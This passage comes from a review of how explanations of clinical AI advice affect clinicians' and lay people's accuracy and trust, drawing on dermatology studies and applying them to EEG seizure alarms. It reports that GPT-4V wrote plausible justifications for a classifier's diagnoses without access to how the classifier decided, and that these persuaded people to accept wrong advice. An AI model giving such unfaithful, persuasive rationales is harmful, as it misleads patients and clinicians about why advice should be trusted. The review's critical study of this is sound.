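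This is plausible, but the change in accuracy is a poor measure of resistance here. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. Suppose a physician writes "eczema" for a rash caused by Lyme disease, then switches to the network's wrong suggestion of psoriasis. She has followed bad advice, but her accuracy doesn't change because she was wrong both times. Counting how often physicians adopted the network's wrong diagnosis would be a much better test.

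The study's measure of deference has a similar flaw. It classes people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, but each physician saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two such images 78% of the time, and so be classed as deferential. A lay person who also ignored the AI but was right 70% of the time on an easier task would be classed as deferential only 9% of the time.

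The flaw also affects the comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and, after adjustment, were deferential 6.7 points more often than the physicians. People who know less would appear more deferential on this measure even if they relied on the AI no more than others did, though the students may well have relied on it more.

The order in which physicians see the AI's suggestion may matter too. Some physicians in each group made a diagnosis before seeing the suggestion. The rest saw it from the start and then reconsidered their answer with the suggestion hidden. Among physicians who received written reasons, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the suggestion first. After adjustment the difference was 12 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 29. Among physicians who received only the prediction, there was no difference.

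Columbia DBMI describes this effect as noticeable even in physicians, which is a stronger claim than the preprint's figures support. Final accuracy also differed by only 2 points between the two orders. Asking for the clinician's own diagnosis first is still a sensible precaution, because it did not reduce accuracy and it records what she thought before the AI could influence her.

### Overreliance and persuasive explanations

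Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when one should have rejected it. A second experiment by Xu and colleagues measured it more convincingly, because participants were more accurate without AI than those in the first, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy more. In the second experiment, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each person saw. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI, but the benefit depended heavily on whether the advice was right.

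| Display | Change with correct advice | Change with wrong advice | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written reasons had the largest effect both when the AI's advice was correct and when it was wrong, widening the gap between the two by a statistically significant 11.3 points compared with the prediction alone. The reasons evidently made people more willing to accept the AI's answer but did not help them judge whether it was right.

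The way the researchers produced the text helps explain this. An image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the label and asked it to explain the diagnosis. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mole's asymmetry, colour and border. These features were partly visible, so the argument sounded reasonable.

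Such text can be faithful to the classifier only by luck, because GPT-4V gets no information about how the classifier reached its answer. Randomising the classifier's weights would not change GPT-4V's input if the label happened to stay the same. A system that used a language model in this way to explain seizure alarms would have the same problem, however well the explanations matched a neurologist's vocabulary.

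The quality of the explanation affected lay people less than it should have. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons still raised accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images and 11 points more than heat maps. This helped because the advice was right, but people who accept advice for poor reasons are likely to accept wrong advice too.

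Whether a persuasive explanation helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the prediction alone, the written reasons added 4.8 points when the advice was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of correct advice, the net effect is:

4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above about 58%. In the experiment p was 83%, so the written reasons raised accuracy. For the logistic regression that Pinto and colleagues explained to clinicians, only about three in 100 alarms came before a seizure. If people reacted to explained alarms as they did to explained advice about moles, the written reasons would lower their accuracy on those alarms by about 6 percentage points. The exact figure wouldn't apply to a different task, but the possible loss of accuracy is worrying for any predictor whose alarms are mostly false.

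An average can also hide which errors an AI prevents. Lay people's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but only 0.5 on melanomas, so the AI mainly reduced their false alarms. A study of seizure detection should likewise count missed seizures and false alarms separately.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Two studies of melanoma diagnosis had more encouraging results with a different kind of explanation. Their classifier learned from dermatologists' annotations to recognise the visual characteristics that dermatologists use in diagnosis. It names those characteristics and marks where they appear in the image.

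In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that dermatologists trusted explainable AI more than conventional AI and were more confident in their diagnoses when using it. Their accuracy was slightly higher, but not significantly so.

The second study did find a significant improvement. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists while they diagnosed 16 images each, half of them melanomas. Their accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw the explanation. The gain of 2.8 points is roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

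Each dermatologist saw the AI's predictions for 16 images, then saw the predictions with explanations for the same images. The second look alone could have improved accuracy. Practice with the task and the AI could help even if doctors remember medical images poorly, as the researchers argue, citing radiology studies. Showing half the dermatologists the explained version first would have been an easy way to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of a second look.

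Some of the gain may also have come from clinicians following the AI more often. In the 753 readings with usable eye-tracking data, disagreements with the classifier fell from 109 to 95 once the explanations appeared. The classifier was 86.5% accurate in internal testing, so agreeing with it more often would usually help, whether or not the explanations made its errors easier to spot.

The eye movements do suggest that the dermatologists weren't accepting the AI's output blindly. Their eyes settled on more points when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed. The averages were 19.6 and 14.2 with the prediction alone, and 22.7 and 16.7 with explanations, which gave them more to look at.

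The researchers suggest several reasons why accuracy improved significantly only in the second study. The classifier was better, the dermatologists had fewer extra questions to answer, and the display showed only the explanation in which the model was most confident, whereas the earlier display showed every explanation, including doubtful ones. Showing fewer explanations may also help in EEG software, which could easily show a clinician hundreds of scores.

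These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose confidence intervals are wide enough to include a benefit of 2.8 points. Detecting a benefit that small with their design would take about 800 physicians per display. Comparing each doctor's own results across conditions, as the melanoma studies did, requires far fewer doctors, but the order of the conditions becomes critical.

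### More confidence without more accuracy

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied 16 clinicians using AICare, a tool that estimates risk from a patient's health records. The clinicians assessed patients with end-stage kidney disease or the risk of premature birth. Each worked both with AICare and in a baseline condition, in a balanced order. With AICare, their confidence rose significantly and their perceived mental workload fell, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

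If clinicians become more confident but no more accurate, they may be less willing to seek a second opinion on the cases they get wrong. However, 16 people are too few to rule out a modest gain or loss in accuracy. The study also can't show whether any one feature raised confidence, because AICare combines a curve of the patient's risk over time, a list of the most influential factors, comparisons with other patients and a recommendation written by a language model.

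AICare's design is still relevant to seizure prediction. During development, clinicians rejected single risk scores because they didn't show how the disease had progressed, so AICare shows a curve of risk over time. Pinto and colleagues also found that curves over time were the most intuitive of their explanations. With AICare, doctors can also check a rise in risk against laboratory results they understand.

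Senior clinicians using AICare explored the data more actively than junior clinicians and challenged the AI's reasoning more, which made them slightly slower. Junior clinicians interacted with AICare less and used it to structure their own analysis. This may be efficient, but it leaves them more likely to miss something important if the AI omits it.

### Reviews of clinicians' trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies and did not change it in three. In the other two, trust rose or fell depending on the form of the explanation. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten.

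The count of five out of ten is not an estimate of how often explanations increase trust, because the studies measured different things. One asked 295 physicians about their intention to use explainable AI. Another had two physicians rate three systems. A third used 13 radiologists' confidence in their readings of knee images as a stand-in for trust and found no association between confidence and accuracy.

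One of the larger studies in the review, by Gaube and colleagues, showed chest or other X-rays with and without the relevant area marked.

The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors. The marks improved the non-radiologists' accuracy, but the improvement for radiologists was not significant. Neither group became noticeably more confident, and trust hardly changed.

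Two of the reviewed studies, both by Naiseh and colleagues, looked at how doctors and pharmacists use explanations of AI advice on cancer treatment. Some skipped the explanations because they found them redundant, too complex or too slow to read. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already believed. Explanations used mainly for confirmation will raise clinicians' confidence whether they are right or wrong.

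A newer review, *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025), is somewhat more positive about trust. It covers 31 evaluations of clinical AI advice given with explanations. More than 80% used post-hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally improved trust and diagnostic confidence, but they often increased mental workload and didn't match how clinicians reason.

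Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that more trust is not always better. A single trust rating collected at the end of a session can't show whether clinicians trusted correct outputs more and wrong outputs less, because the two changes could cancel out.

### What could carry over to EEG

The findings apply best to seizure detection, because an expert can check a highlighted rhythm against the EEG trace much as a dermatologist checks a mole. The melanoma studies suggest describing that rhythm in the reader's own terms, which might be "repeated discharges at 3 a second, slowing over ten seconds", rather than marking it with a patch of colour. A faithful description is harder to produce, since most seizure detectors were not trained to recognise neurologists' criteria.

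Differences in expertise make it hard to predict who would benefit from an explanation. Primary care physicians judging rashes are more like the nurses and non-specialist doctors who read EEGs with ProtoPMed-EEG than like epilepsy specialists. If these physicians and the EEG readers respond alike, the bar chart of probabilities may have helped the EEG readers more than the example EEG did. But the non-specialists in Gaube's study benefited from marks on an X-ray, and the specialists in the second melanoma study also benefited from explanations, so experience alone doesn't determine whether an explanation helps.

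EEG recordings also take much longer to review than photographs. A dermatologist can see an entire mole at a glance, so a heat map saves her little searching. Software that points to the right ten seconds of a 24-hour EEG could save a reader hours. The skin trials may therefore underestimate the value of explanations that help a reader find evidence, as opposed to those meant to justify a conclusion.

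Time pressure, however, is likely to make explanations less useful for seizure alarms. The skin study included only participants who averaged between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per image, and no patient was waiting. A nurse responding to a seizure alarm in intensive care may have only moments to decide, and is therefore more likely to skip a complicated explanation or accept a fluent one without checking it.

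Asking clinicians for their own opinion first would work for a short diagnostic EEG. They could mark suspected seizures and then compare their marks with the software's. Asking first wouldn't work for continuous monitoring, where the alarm is meant to draw attention to a recording that nobody is watching.

Expertise may protect clinicians from bad explanations, but this protection is least likely to extend to seizure prediction. Physicians can reject a bad argument about a rash because they know what the disease looks like, whereas neurologists don't know what preictal activity looks like. Except when they spot an artefact, neurologists may be closer to the lay people judging moles, who had to judge an explanation by whether it sounded right because they couldn't check it.

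Patients and parents would be in that position with every alarm from a wearable device. The lay experiment is probably the better guide to how they would respond, although it can't reproduce the fear of a seizure or the fatigue of repeated false alarms. A written explanation that sounds confident could persuade a patient to take a fast-acting drug she doesn't need, or to stay home for an afternoon because of a seizure that never comes.
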